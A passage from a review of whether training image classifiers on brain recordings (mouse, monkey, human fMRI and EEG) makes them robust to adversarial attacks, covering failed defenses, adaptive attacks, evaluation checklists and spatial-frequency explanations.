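A neuron that averages 7 spikes often fires two or three more or fewer on a single viewing. Suppose that on one viewing the cat gives 9 and 4 spikes and the fox gives 4 and 9. Each count is within one standard deviation of its average, yet the similarity of cat and fox drops from 0.80 to −0.47. The network's value is already −0.45, so the loss would barely correct this pair, even though it needed the most correction.

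Repeating each picture many times would average out the noise but leave less recording time for new pictures. Li's group repeated only 100 pictures, ten times each, and showed the other 5,000 once. They then trained a small CNN to predict every neuron's response from the picture and the mouse's pupil position, pupil size and running speed, which also affect the neurons. They used these predictions as the training target in place of the raw responses, and gave more weight to neurons that were reliable and easy to predict. For the repeated pictures, the model's similarities had a correlation of 0.73 with the averages over all viewings, compared with 0.39 for similarities from single viewings.

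A predictive model can also supply responses to pictures the animal never saw. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) used one in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* to generate macaque responses to all 100,000 of their training images. Co-training on these raised accuracy on corrupted images to 118% of an ordinary network's, compared with 109% for co-training on the real responses. The team credits the removal of noise and the larger set of images, which were also the ones the network was learning to classify. However, the network learns from predicted brain responses instead of recorded ones, so some of the benefit could come from the predictive model itself.

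### Mouse V1 under attack

The mice in Li's study could run on a treadmill while they watched grayscale photographs, each for half a second. A microscope recorded about 8,000 V1 neurons at a time. The team averaged the similarities over eight recording sessions and used them to co-train a ResNet18 on grayscale CIFAR-10 images. Training determined how the matching to V1 was divided among layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, and usually assigned it to a single layer, most often layer 5.

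To test the network, the researchers looked for the smallest change that would make it misclassify each of 1,000 images, and reported the median size. They used PGD for L∞ changes and a gradient-guided boundary attack for L2 changes, tuning both separately for each network. They compared the network with three others of the same architecture: one trained without any matching, one trained to match a shuffled version of the mouse similarities, and one trained to match a layer of VGG19 (a standard CNN) that earlier work had found to resemble V1.

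| Matching target | Median L∞ change | In brightness steps | Median L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| VGG19 features | 0.0028 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The mouse data raised the tolerated L∞ change by 36%. But more than half of that gain also came from the shuffled similarities, which contain no information about which pictures look alike to a mouse. The real recordings added only about a tenth of a brightness step beyond that. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) later reported better robustness from a version of this method that needs no neural recordings.

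The recordings helped more against random noise. At the strongest noise level tested, the mouse-trained network classified about 50% of images correctly and the ordinary one about 20%, with both controls in between. Matching the raw recordings, without the predictive model, gave no comparable boost. The team didn't test that version against attacks.

Li's group compared their network with an adversarially trained one, which tolerated a median L∞ change of 0.029, or 7.4 brightness steps, more than eight times the 0.0034 that theirs tolerated. They argue that adversarial training is computationally demanding and protects against a narrower range of attacks. Their own method roughly doubled the training time. In further tests with six more attacks, it helped against L1, L2 and L∞ changes, though not against L0 attacks, which limit how many values the attacker may change but not by how much.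 The protection was therefore fairly broad but weak throughout. They suggested adding brain data to adversarial training, which seems more sensible than replacing it, given how small the gain was.

### Passing on robustness through clean images

Safarani and colleagues tested whether a network can learn robustness from another system's responses to clean images. They built an artificial teacher by training the early layers of a network on corrupted images until those layers gave similar output whatever the corruption, then fitting an extra layer that turned this output into simulated V1 responses. A new network learned to classify clean images and to predict the teacher's responses to the same images. It saw no corrupted images during training, yet in most cases it handled corruptions nearly as well as the teacher did. This answers part of the worry about clean images, because it shows that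 a network can learn robustness from responses to them, at least when the robustness is to corruptions and the teacher is itself a network.

The team then used monkeys as the teacher. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques over 32 sessions, while the animals looked at about 24,000 grayscale ImageNet pictures for 120 milliseconds each. The student was a VGG19 learning to classify a grayscale version of Tiny ImageNet. It predicted the neurons from a layer in its third block, so the brain data could shape only the layers up to that point. Training also learned the balance between the two tasks, through the loss

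L = L_class/σ_c² + L_neural/(2σ_n²) + log σ_c + log σ_n

A larger σ gives its task less weight, but it also raises the log term, so training can't lower the loss simply by ignoring a task.

The resulting network beat the ordinary one on 9 of 14 kinds of corruption, mostly noise, blur and digital damage such as compression. It did no better on weather effects such as fog, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 49.3% to 46.3%. A control network trained to match shuffled responses scored 98% of the ordinary network's accuracy on corrupted images, so here the gain did depend on pairing each picture with the right responses. When the team varied the share of neural data in training, versions that predicted the neurons better were also more robust. This link was about 200 times weaker with shuffled data.

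To see what the monkey data had changed, the researchers looked for images that reproduced the activity of the matched layer with limited contrast. The contrast in such an image has to be where the layer is most sensitive. When the original was noisy, reconstructions from the ordinary network contained more of the background noise, while those from the monkey-trained network contained more of the objects' edges. On 70 photographs without noise, reconstructions from the monkey-trained network also had more contrast in the regions where people tend to look, as predicted by a separate model of eye movements. The researchers stress that this is only a correlation.

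Safarani's study did not include adversarial attacks. The experiments with simulated V1 front ends showed that a change can help with corruptions and do nothing for attacks, so Safarani's results support the idea of transfer more than they support co-training as a defense.

### Recordings from later visual areas

IT tolerates changes in an object's position much better than V1 does, which makes it a more promising source of training data. Joel Dapello, who had led the VOneNet work, tested this approach with another group of colleagues in a 2023 study. They took a CORnet-S pretrained on ImageNet and used CKA to match it to recordings of 188 neurons in macaque IT, made while the animals viewed 2,880 grayscale pictures of objects.

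| Test pictures | PGD budget | Gain over the baseline network |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in the recordings | L∞, 0.001 | 20.9 points |
| Same kind as in the recordings | L2, 0.25 | 13.3 points |
| COCO, a set of everyday photographs | L∞, 0.002 | 11.1 points |
| COCO | L2, 0.2 | 9.6 points |

The gains on COCO show that the protection extended beyond pictures like those the monkeys saw. The study also tested its networks against animals left out of training. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) recounts that the networks became better matches for IT in those animals too, and that they behaved more like people. The networks had evidently learned something that monkeys share, beyond the quirks of a few neurons.

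However, the perturbation budgets were tiny. A twenty-point gain is large at 0.001, a quarter of a brightness step, but it is little evidence of how robust a network would be at RobustBench's 4/255.

Jain and colleagues matched V1, V4 (an intermediate area) and IT at once. They trained the small CORnet-Z on CIFAR-100 and tested it on 19 kinds of corruption, but not on attacks. One loss, DCCA, transforms the network's activity and the brain's to make the two correlate as strongly as possible. It gave no significant improvement when the team matched all three areas, and it helped with only two corruptions when they matched IT alone. Another loss, VICReg, pulls matching responses together while keeping the features varied, and it helped with four corruptions. The team used raw recordings and suggests that a predictive model might have done better.

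Shuffling the recordings as a control made the DCCA network much worse on every corruption, even though the unshuffled version was no better than a network without brain data. Wrong pairings can evidently do harm, so a co-trained network that beats its shuffled control may still have gained nothing from the recordings. To show a benefit, it must also beat an ordinary network.

Researchers usually can't implant electrodes in people's brains, so human studies use weaker signals. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) used EEG, which measures electrical activity at the scalp. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood flow, and each measurement averages over tens of thousands of neurons. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, used fMRI scans of one person who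 had viewed nearly 10,000 photographs. They built a predictive model for each of seven visual areas, from V1 to TO, near the end of the visual pathway. They also trained seven ResNet18s, one per area, to classify 50 kinds of ImageNet objects while predicting that area's responses.

The networks matched to V1 and V2 resisted PGD attacks somewhat better than ordinary ones. The V4 network did better than those two, the networks for later areas did better still, and the TO network did best. The order held under AutoAttack and three other attacks, and it was similar with scans from three other people. Control networks matched to an untrained model's output, or to predicted responses to the wrong pictures, were about as easy to fool as an ordinary network. These controls are more convincing than Li's, where shuffled data produced much of the gain. The ranking of areas is less certain, because TO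 also had the cleanest signal and the most accurate predictive model. The paper leaves open whether TO's advantage comes from what TO does or from how well the scanner measured it.

The same models also benefit at larger perturbation budgets than the monkey study used. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, report that the robustness gap between brain-matched and control networks is prominent at 4/255 and varied little over five training runs. The task had only 50 classes, and the 2024 study reports accuracy under attack as a share of each network's clean accuracy, so the scores aren't comparable with RobustBench's.

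The 2026 study also tested whether matching a brain helps simply because it makes a network rely on coarser patterns. The more robust networks did rely less on the finest detail, and more on very coarse patterns and on a band of medium-fine detail that people need to recognize objects. Reliance on that medium-fine band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness. But new networks trained to favor the band, without any brain data, became easier to fool. Training networks to favor coarse patterns helped only modestly, although it changed what they relied on far more than the brain data had. The study concludes that the shift toward these patterns is probably a by-product of learning brain-like features and not the main source of the protection.

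## The view that these defenses mostly defeat weak attacks

Most of the evidence so far comes from attacks that a defense's own designers chose and ran. Skeptics think this makes the evidence much weaker than it looks. An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is poor, and the accuracy figure looks the same in both cases. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack is enough to break a defense, while a defender has to show that no attack works. With a new mechanism, it is even harder to tell a robust network from a poor attack, since the standard attacks were built for ordinary networks and may simply not work on an unusual one.

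Skeptics can also point to a long record of failed defenses. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. One early failure outside that count was a defense taken directly from neuroscience.

### The saturated network

An artificial neuron adds up all of its inputs, so many tiny changes can accumulate. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, pointed out that real neurons are bad at this kind of addition. Their inputs arrive on branching dendrites, where ion channels switch on abruptly, so only about 10 to 100 inputs can add up linearly. Much of the dendritic tree is far below or far above the switching point, where a small change in input has no effect.

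Nayebi and Ganguli didn't simulate dendrites. They trained ordinary networks whose neurons would sit in a similar all-or-nothing state. For a neuron with input h and the S-shaped output σ(h) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), they added a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_task + λ · Σ σ(hᵢ)(1 − σ(hᵢ))

The sum runs over all the neurons, and λ rises gradually during training. The penalty is small when every neuron is saturated, with its output close to 0 or 1 on one of the flat ends of the S. σ(h)(1 − σ(h)) is also the slope of the curve, and backpropagation multiplies an attacker's gradient by that slope at every layer. The training therefore reduced the slope that a gradient attack needs.

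On MNIST digits, under a one-step attack at ε = 0.25, an ordinary sigmoid network scored 0%, an adversarially trained one 81.7% and the saturated one 94.4%, even though the saturated network wasn't trained on adversarial examples. A saturated CNN scored 98.5%. Nayebi and Ganguli also tried stronger attacks. In one test, they took 30 million gradient steps to try to make the saturated network classify a 3 as a 7, and failed. A method that also estimates the curvature of the loss usually fooled the ordinary network in one or two steps, but it usually failed on the saturated network even after 1,000 steps.

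Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, rebuilt the sigmoid network, along with a version using ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs. They ran the one-step attack first as usual and then with a repaired gradient.

| Rebuilt network | Clean accuracy | Ordinary one-step attack | With repaired gradient |
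|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary training | 98% | 2.5% | not needed |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

In the saturated sigmoid network, over 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero. The rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than those in the ordinary network, which suggests that they were mostly rounding error. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so the attack returned the image unchanged. It succeeded on 62% of the few images it did change.

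Brendel and Bethge repaired the attack by lowering the gain, the factor that multiplies h before it enters the S-curve. For a neuron with an input of 40, the output differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is too little for a computer to store, so the computer records the output as 1 and the slope as 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. With a gain of 0.1, the input becomes 4, the output is 0.982, and the slope is 0.1 × 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.0018. The neuron is still almost fully on, but its slope is now large enough to use. The slope also has the right sign, because the S-curve rises everywhere at any gain. The one-step attack needs only the sign of each gradient entry, so a rough estimate is enough. Brendel and Bethge computed the gradient on a low-gain copy and gave the resulting image to the original network. Their attack worked well at gains below about 0.001, which suggests that many of the network's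 neurons were far more saturated than the one in this example. In the ReLU version, the final class probabilities had saturated instead, and scaling down the last layer's activations fixed that.

The original experiments hinted that the attacks were weak. When Nayebi and Ganguli blended a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 7 along a straight line, the network's answer switched partway. A path from 3 to 7 therefore existed, yet 30 million gradient steps had not led to one. Their analysis of the network's geometry is consistent with this, since the output hardly changes over long distances and then jumps at the border between classes. They considered this flatness a source of robustness, but flatness around an image doesn't show how far the image is from the border.

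Brendel and Bethge had no access to the original source code, so they could not rule out that their networks differed from Nayebi and Ganguli's in some important way. They concluded only that nobody had yet shown the robustness to be more than a numerical artifact.

Nayebi and Ganguli also argued that the distribution of their networks' weights offered protection that didn't depend on saturation. Like the brain, the networks had many weights near zero and a few very large ones. For a given sum of squared weights, this pattern lowers the sum of absolute weights, which an L∞ attack on a linear classifier exploits. In simulations, this pattern raised the change needed to fool such a classifier, relative to the strength of the input, by almost 40%, and by up to 300% with weights drawn from the saturated networks. The argument is sound for linear classifiers, but the rebuilt networks had similarly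 lopsided weights and still fell to 1.7% and 8.4%, so the effect can't have protected them much.

The same numerical failure can happen in networks that nobody has tried to defend. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks trained to read ballot marks that often gave one answer a probability of exactly 1. Their gradients were then zero, so the standard attacks failed. Changing the attack's loss function made the attacks work.

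### What the surveys of broken defenses found

Saturation was one of many man-made defenses that obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues found seven such defenses, and broke six completely and the seventh partially. One of the six, thermometer encoding, was designed for much the same reason as the saturated network, to stop a network from behaving linearly. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The hard steps leave no gradient to follow, so Athalye's group replaced them with smooth ramps when computing the gradient. The other two defenses in their survey were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not overturn the claims made for either.

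Designers responded by testing more carefully. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defenses tested against some adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet all thirteen defenses they surveyed failed. A common reason was that designers had reused an adaptive attack built for another defense without working out how to adapt it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. They stayed as close as possible to plain gradient descent, with a loss function chosen to suit the defense.

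One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which neurons win, which makes the class scores jump. The gradient is therefore correct at the point where the attacker computes it but useless a short distance away. The defense's designers ran PGD for only 20 to 40 steps. They also tried attacks computed on a separately trained copy of the network, a method that often fails even against weak defenses. Tramèr's team smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted versions of the image at every step.

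The table gives results from both surveys, all on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255.

| Defense | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which "cleans" images with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

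Adversarial training alone keeps about 47% accuracy in the same setting, so both combined defenses did worse than adversarial training by itself. If the added mechanism severely weakens the attack used in training, the network never trains against a strong one. Both Li's and Dapello's groups proposed adding their brain-inspired defenses to adversarial training. The benefits might well be additive, but only if the training attack can overcome the biological component.

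Tramèr and colleagues argue that the original tests of the thirteen defenses could not have shown whether the ideas behind them worked, not that the ideas are worthless. Their view that adaptive attacks cannot be automated may not hold for much longer. In early 2025 Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 real defenses and 24 simplified textbook versions. The best agent on the real defenses succeeded 21% of the time, and the best on the textbook versions 75%. Models have improved much since then, so designers now have less excuse for not testing their defenses against adaptive attacks.

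### A high AutoAttack score with little behind it

A fixed suite such as AutoAttack catches many but not all of these failures. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built a network that beats it. They put a small image-denoising network in front of a finished classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the data, at a very low learning rate. The front end learned to return almost the same image it received. The front end has no rounding steps or noise, and it includes a shortcut connection of the kind engineers use to keep gradients from vanishing.

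On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet18 with this front end kept 88% accuracy under PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of the suite, cut accuracy to 1%. Boytsov's group then combined three such networks and picked one at random for each query. Switching networks between queries obscures whether a change to the image has helped the attack, so accuracy under Square Attack rose back to 74%.

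The most extreme result came from classifiers already adversarially trained at a small budget. An ensemble of three, each with a front end, kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, even though the team used the suite's averaging version and added Square Attack. The best RobustBench entry they listed for CIFAR-10 had 71.1%. A very simple adaptive attack cut the ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%. Because the front end barely changes the image, the team ignored it, computed adversarial examples for the classifiers behind it, and fed these to the full ensemble.

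Randomness alone doesn't explain the gap, because AutoAttack worked well on random ensembles that had no front end. It failed only when randomness was combined with hidden gradients. The team also found a sign that could have revealed the problem. Accuracy under the gradient attacks declined slowly as the budget grew, and did not reach zero even when the attacker could replace the whole image.

This case raises doubts about simulated retinas and V1 models, which are also front ends and often noisy. It shows that gradients aren't necessarily useful just because every component has a derivative.

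### The defenders' reply

The people who build brain-inspired defenses know this history, and some of them contributed to it. Wieland Brendel co-wrote the comment on saturated networks, the survey of thirteen defenses, and the mouse study by Li's group. Dapello and colleagues also thank him for advice on attacking their VOneNets. Researchers who build brain-inspired defenses hold that the poor record of defenses in general doesn't settle whether a particular one works.

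In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (2020), the VOneNet paper, one reviewer wrote that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" and found such evidence largely lacking. The reviewer worried that the attack's steps were too small, that averaging ten gradients might not cancel such strong noise, and that the team had used only PGD. Dapello's group answered with extra controls on step size and averaging, which lowered the VOneNet's accuracy by only a few points. The reviewer remained "somewhat skeptical", partly because nobody had explained why the block should work, but supported publication because the team would release its code.

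Dapello and colleagues also trained a VOneNet with noise as usual, then switched the noise off for both the attacker and the network. The network kept over half of its gain over ResNet50. Random gradients can't explain the remaining gain, because without noise there is nothing to average. Better attacks removed nearly all of the saturated network's accuracy but lowered the VOneNet's by only a few points. Still, the published controls don't include a gradient-free attack, the kind that exposed the weakness of Boytsov's single networks.

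This objection applies less to co-trained networks. After training they are ordinary CNNs, with no noise or unusual components, and the fMRI-trained networks from Shao's group kept their advantage under AutoAttack. Training alone can still make gradients useless to an attacker, as it did in the ballot readers, but for most of these networks the small attack budgets used in testing are a more serious weakness than the gradients.

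### Tests for every mechanism

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of warning signs might not catch every case, and they were right. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined a noise-based defense that had shown none of the signs. Averaging 25 gradients per step cut its accuracy from 60.6% to 44.5%, while the same network without the noise scored 50.9%. A useful set of tests therefore has to include attacks built for the mechanism, as well as a search for symptoms:

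- *Usable gradients.* The evaluator counts how many gradient entries are exactly zero and replaces any step that rounds, saturates or spikes with a smooth one. If the network is random, the evaluator averages more and more draws until accuracy stops falling.
- *A way around the mechanism.* One attack targets the network with the biological part removed, simplified or made noise-free, and the evaluator then tries the resulting images on the full network. Another uses no gradients at all.
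- *The whole range of budgets.* Accuracy should fall steadily to zero as the budget grows, and the range should include RobustBench's standard budgets.
- *Enough effort.* More steps, different step sizes and fresh starting points should no longer make a difference.
- *A test of the attack itself.* *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes modifying the classifier so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. A sound attack should find at least 95% of them. The attack behind one published defense found 4%, and it found all of them after its evaluators properly froze some layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75.
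- *Fair comparisons.* The same network without the mechanism shows whether there is any gain, and an adversarially trained one shows whether the gain is large. Each should face the strongest attack available against it.

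## The view that generic smoothing explains the gains from brain data

A co-trained network can be harder to fool without having learned anything that requires brain data. The matching term in the loss restricts what the network can learn, and many other restrictions also make networks less sensitive to small changes in their input. People who hold this middle position accept that the gains are real, though small, but doubt that they depend on the brain data. Others have made a similar case about V1 front ends by replacing the simulated cortex with wavelets.

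Suppose the correct class leads by a score of m, and an input change of size 1 can reduce that lead by at most K. An attacker then needs a change of at least m/K. Smoothing lowers K, and anything that does so without lowering m in proportion raises this minimum, whether it is a blur, a penalty on large weights or training on brain recordings. This could explain why even shuffled similarities helped in the mouse experiments.

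### Coarse structure and fine detail

The most specific version of this view concerns spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of striped waves. Low frequencies are broad waves that carry overall shapes, and high frequencies are narrow waves that carry edges and texture. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) proposed that brain data help partly because they shift a network toward low frequencies. Several of these researchers had worked on the original mouse study.

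They tested one network co-trained on mouse V1 and one on monkey V1, each against an ordinary network of the same design. For every image, they searched for the smallest change that made the network assign a wrong class chosen in advance. They then split these changes into waves of different frequencies and found the half-power frequency, below which half of the energy lies. An attack concentrates on whatever the network is sensitive to, so a low half-power frequency suggests that the network relies on coarse structure.

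Their other test used hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another. As the cutoff between the two rises, the low-frequency picture supplies more of the hybrid. The reversal frequency is the cutoff at which the network is equally likely to choose either picture's label, so a lower value again means that the network relies more on coarse structure.

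| Measure | Ordinary ResNet18 | With mouse V1 | Ordinary VGG19 | With monkey V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average smallest change, in brightness steps | 1.34 | 3.09 | 1.93 | 2.64 |
| Half-power frequency, in cycles per pixel | 0.442 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.306 |
| Reversal frequency, as a share of the highest possible | 0.528 | 0.371 | 0.426 | 0.376 |

The mouse network fits the smoothing account well. The wavelength at which it was most vulnerable rose from about 2.3 to about 3.2 pixels, and its biggest gains on corrupted images were against noise, which is mostly high-frequency. This may be because mouse V1 neurons prefer low spatial frequencies, about 0.04 cycles per degree. The pictures in the experiment were 67.5 degrees high, so that is 2.7 cycles per picture. For the monkeys, the same calculation (2.43 cycles per degree × 6.7 degrees) gives about 16 cycles per picture.

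The monkey network fits this view less well. It tolerated changes 37% larger than its ordinary counterpart did, but its half-power frequency barely changed. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that aren't low-frequency.

They then examined networks trained without brain data, most of them from RobustBench. All the robust ones, including those trained only to handle corruptions, had lower half-power frequencies than ordinary networks. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* similarly found that robust networks prefer lower frequencies, and that this brings them closer to V1 neurons. Low-frequency preference and robustness are clearly correlated, but these comparisons can't establish which causes the other.

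### What blurring does

A more direct test is to impose the preference without a brain. Li and colleagues put a fixed Gaussian blur in front of a ResNet18 and trained it on color CIFAR-10. A blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies a wave of f cycles per pixel by

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

The Gaussian blur had σ = 1.5 pixels, which keeps about 90% of the strength of a wave that repeats every 20 pixels but only 6% of one that repeats every 4. The attacker can still change every pixel by the full budget, but fine patterns barely reach the network, so the attack has to rely on broad ones. Natural images already vary a lot at that scale, so a small broad change is less likely to push an image into another class.

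The blurred network kept about 90% clean accuracy and withstood larger attacks than ordinary networks. Li and colleagues describe it as on a par with engineered models in robustness, though some of those models were trained only against image corruptions. Stronger blurring eventually lowered accuracy on corrupted images. On ImageNet, robust networks also differed more from the pattern seen in blurred networks, which suggests that frequency explains less of the robustness for larger images.

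In 2026, Shao and colleagues replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with blurred copies instead of adding a layer, and found no gain in robustness. The two results may be compatible, because a fixed blur removes fine detail from every image, including the attacker's. A network trained on a mixture of sharp and blurred images still receives sharp ones in use, and can rely on their fine detail.

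To discourage that reliance, the team also tried phase scrambling. Each wave has a strength and a phase, which fixes where its stripes fall. Scrambling the phases outside a chosen band keeps the same amount of fine detail but makes it meaningless, so the network has a reason to ignore it. The new phase is

φ′ = angle of [ M · exp(iφ) + (1 − M) · exp(iφᵣ) ]

where φ is the original phase, φᵣ a random one, and M runs from 1 inside the band to 0 far outside it. One version preserved only waves below 3.5 cycles per image, each at least 64 pixels long. Another, the mixed version, preserved the frequencies that survive blurs of various strengths.

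Those experiments produced the modest gains mentioned earlier. The most useful comparison comes from a further experiment, in which the team used nearly the same training recipe for the frequency-trained networks as for its fMRI-matched ones. The strict version shifted reliance toward low frequencies about twice as far as brain matching had, but was no more robust than any of the brain-matched networks. The mixed version shifted reliance up to four times as far and was as robust as the network matched to LO, an area involved in recognizing shapes.

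Shao and colleagues argue that such a large shift should have produced a larger gain if low frequencies were the main cause. This argument is reasonable for TO, the area that gave the most robustness. But the LO network was more robust than those matched to V1, V2 and V4, so a frequency bias can protect a network as much as matching any of those three areas does, even if brain matching works in some other way.

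The blurs in earlier work also left some medium-fine detail in the images, and *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) had linked that detail to robustness. But training toward the medium-fine band backfired, so it can't have been the source of the gains from blurring. Scrambling the lowest frequencies during training also did more harm than scrambling the medium-fine band.

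### Replacing the mouse with pixels

The original mouse method needs only a table of how similar the pictures are to one another. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, first posted in October 2024, Elie Attias, Cengiz Pehlevan and Dina Obeid asked whether the table has to come from mouse brain data. They computed each pair's similarity directly from the pixel values and found a correlation of 0.83 with the V1 similarity.

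They kept the original loss and network and replaced only the target. Using the pixel similarities as they stood helped somewhat against random noise and one of the attacks, but not against another. The V1 similarities were more spread out than the pixel ones, so the team exaggerated the contrast with a threshold:

target = 1 if similarity > 0.8, −1 if similarity < −0.8, and 0 otherwise

The extreme targets are set slightly inside 1 and −1 because the arctanh in the loss is infinite at those values. The network should now represent a pair with a pixel similarity of 0.85 as almost identical and a pair at 0.5 as unrelated. It learns to represent very similar pictures as small variations of each other, which is close to what a defense against small changes requires.

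Attias's group tested the result with black-box attacks, which don't use the target network's gradients:

- *Random noise.* The thresholded version did about as well as the version trained on mouse data.
- *Transferred attacks.* The team computed one-step adversarial images on an ordinary network and showed them to the new one. The thresholded target helped, while the plain pixel target did not.
- *Boundary attack.* This version uses only the network's answers. The thresholded network again matched the mouse-trained one.
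- *SimBA.* This attack changes one pixel or one wave at a time and keeps the change if the network's confidence falls. Neither the pixel version nor the mouse version helped.

The shared failure on SimBA suggests that the two targets affect the network in similar ways. The pixel-trained networks also relied more on low frequencies, like the mouse-trained ones. Even 100 pictures, rather than the 5,000 used in the main experiments, gave a useful gain.

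However, the attacks were weak. The boundary attack ran for 50 steps in the robustness tests, compared with 10,000 in the frequency analysis. More importantly, the team did not test the pixel-trained network against PGD, which Li and colleagues had used on the mouse-trained network in 2019. The study makes a good case that pixels can replace mouse V1 data against weak black-box attackers, but it doesn't show that the two work equally well against an attacker who has the weights.

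### Small gains from human EEG

Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) did use white-box attacks in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness*, and they trained on much noisier brain data. The data were public EEG recordings from ten people who had viewed 16,540 photographs of 1,654 kinds of object. The researchers averaged the recordings from four viewings of each picture and kept 17 electrodes at the back of the head, with 100 time points per picture.

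A ResNet50 learned to name the object while an added branch predicted the 1,700 EEG values. The team built 24 versions of this branch, which differed in type and in which of the network's four blocks they took input from. They trained each version three times on each person's data, with a different random start each time, for a total of 720 networks. The table shows the versions' accuracy gains over a ResNet50 without EEG, in percentage points, averaged over people, starts and the larger attack budgets.

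| Attack | Version with the smallest gain | Version with the largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 | 1.9 points | 8.0 points |
| PGD, L∞ | 1.1 points | 4.4 points |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 1.3 points | 7.6 points |

The Carlini–Wagner attack uses a single loss to balance keeping the change small against causing an error. The authors call the effect consistent because all 24 versions gained on average under all three attacks, and limited because the gains were small. Seven of the ten L∞ budgets in the average were also small, at about a quarter of a brightness step or less. The authors found the gains at an L2 budget of 1.0 surprising, but on a standard 224-pixel image that budget comes to about two-thirds of a step per value.

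Networks that predicted the EEG better also tended to be more robust, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61. The team chose to focus on brain activity 90 to 140 milliseconds after the picture appeared because that window gave the highest correlation. Part of the correlation may arise because the choice of which blocks to read affected both prediction and robustness. The four versions that read only the last block gained just 1.9 to 2.9 points under L2 PGD, while the best version read the last two.

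Guo and colleagues also trained control versions of their most robust network on shuffled EEG and on random numbers from two distributions. These controls gained some robustness, but less than the network trained on real EEG. The team acknowledges that the signal's statistics alone helped, and asks which of those statistics matter.

### An experiment to isolate the brain's contribution

Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019), in *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, had already tried to separate some of those statistics. They trained a small network on CIFAR-100 while matching one early layer to similarities from monkey V1. In one control, they shuffled each neuron's responses separately, which preserved how often it fired strongly or weakly but not what it responded to. With the shuffled data, accuracy on ordinary images was nearly as high as with the real data.

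They also used random numbers with the mean and variance of the V1 responses, 0.495 and 0.582² respectively, and others with the same variance but a mean of 5. Both did worse than real V1, but the first was closer on a measure of how sensible the network's mistakes were. The reason may be simple. Their similarity measure doesn't subtract the mean, so two unrelated pictures have a typical similarity of

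mean² / (mean² + variance)

That is about 0.42 with the V1 values and 0.99 with a mean of 5. The first target pushes the layer to keep pictures moderately distinct, and the second pushes it to make them all look alike. Neither target contains any information about the pictures. These results concern accuracy, not attacks, but they show how a control can differ from brain data in an unintended way.

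Existing controls tend to have one of two gaps. Shuffling whole responses among pictures preserves all their statistics but breaks the link to the image. A pixel-based target keeps a link to the image but has different statistics. A better control would have both, and researchers could build one from synthetic neurons:

r(x) = Q Λ^½ u(x) + noise

u(x) is a list of simple features of picture x, such as the brightness of blurred patches, transformed so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Λ contains the spectrum of the real recordings, which is the set of variances along their main directions. Q is a rotation that spreads these directions over the simulated neurons. The synthetic responses then have the same spectrum and number of dimensions as the brain data. The noise should match the variation between repeated viewings of the same picture, and the real and synthetic responses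 should go through the same predictive model.

Researchers should also tune the loss weight and layer separately for each target, with the same computing budget for each. They should test every network with at least AutoAttack and an adaptive attack, over a range of perturbation sizes. If the networks trained with real recordings were still more robust, simple features and response statistics could not explain the difference.

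| Part of the experiment | Who has run it |
|---|---|
| Shuffled responses or similarities | Li and colleagues, Safarani and colleagues, Federer and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, Shao and colleagues |
| Random targets | Federer and colleagues, with V1's mean and variance; Guo and colleagues |
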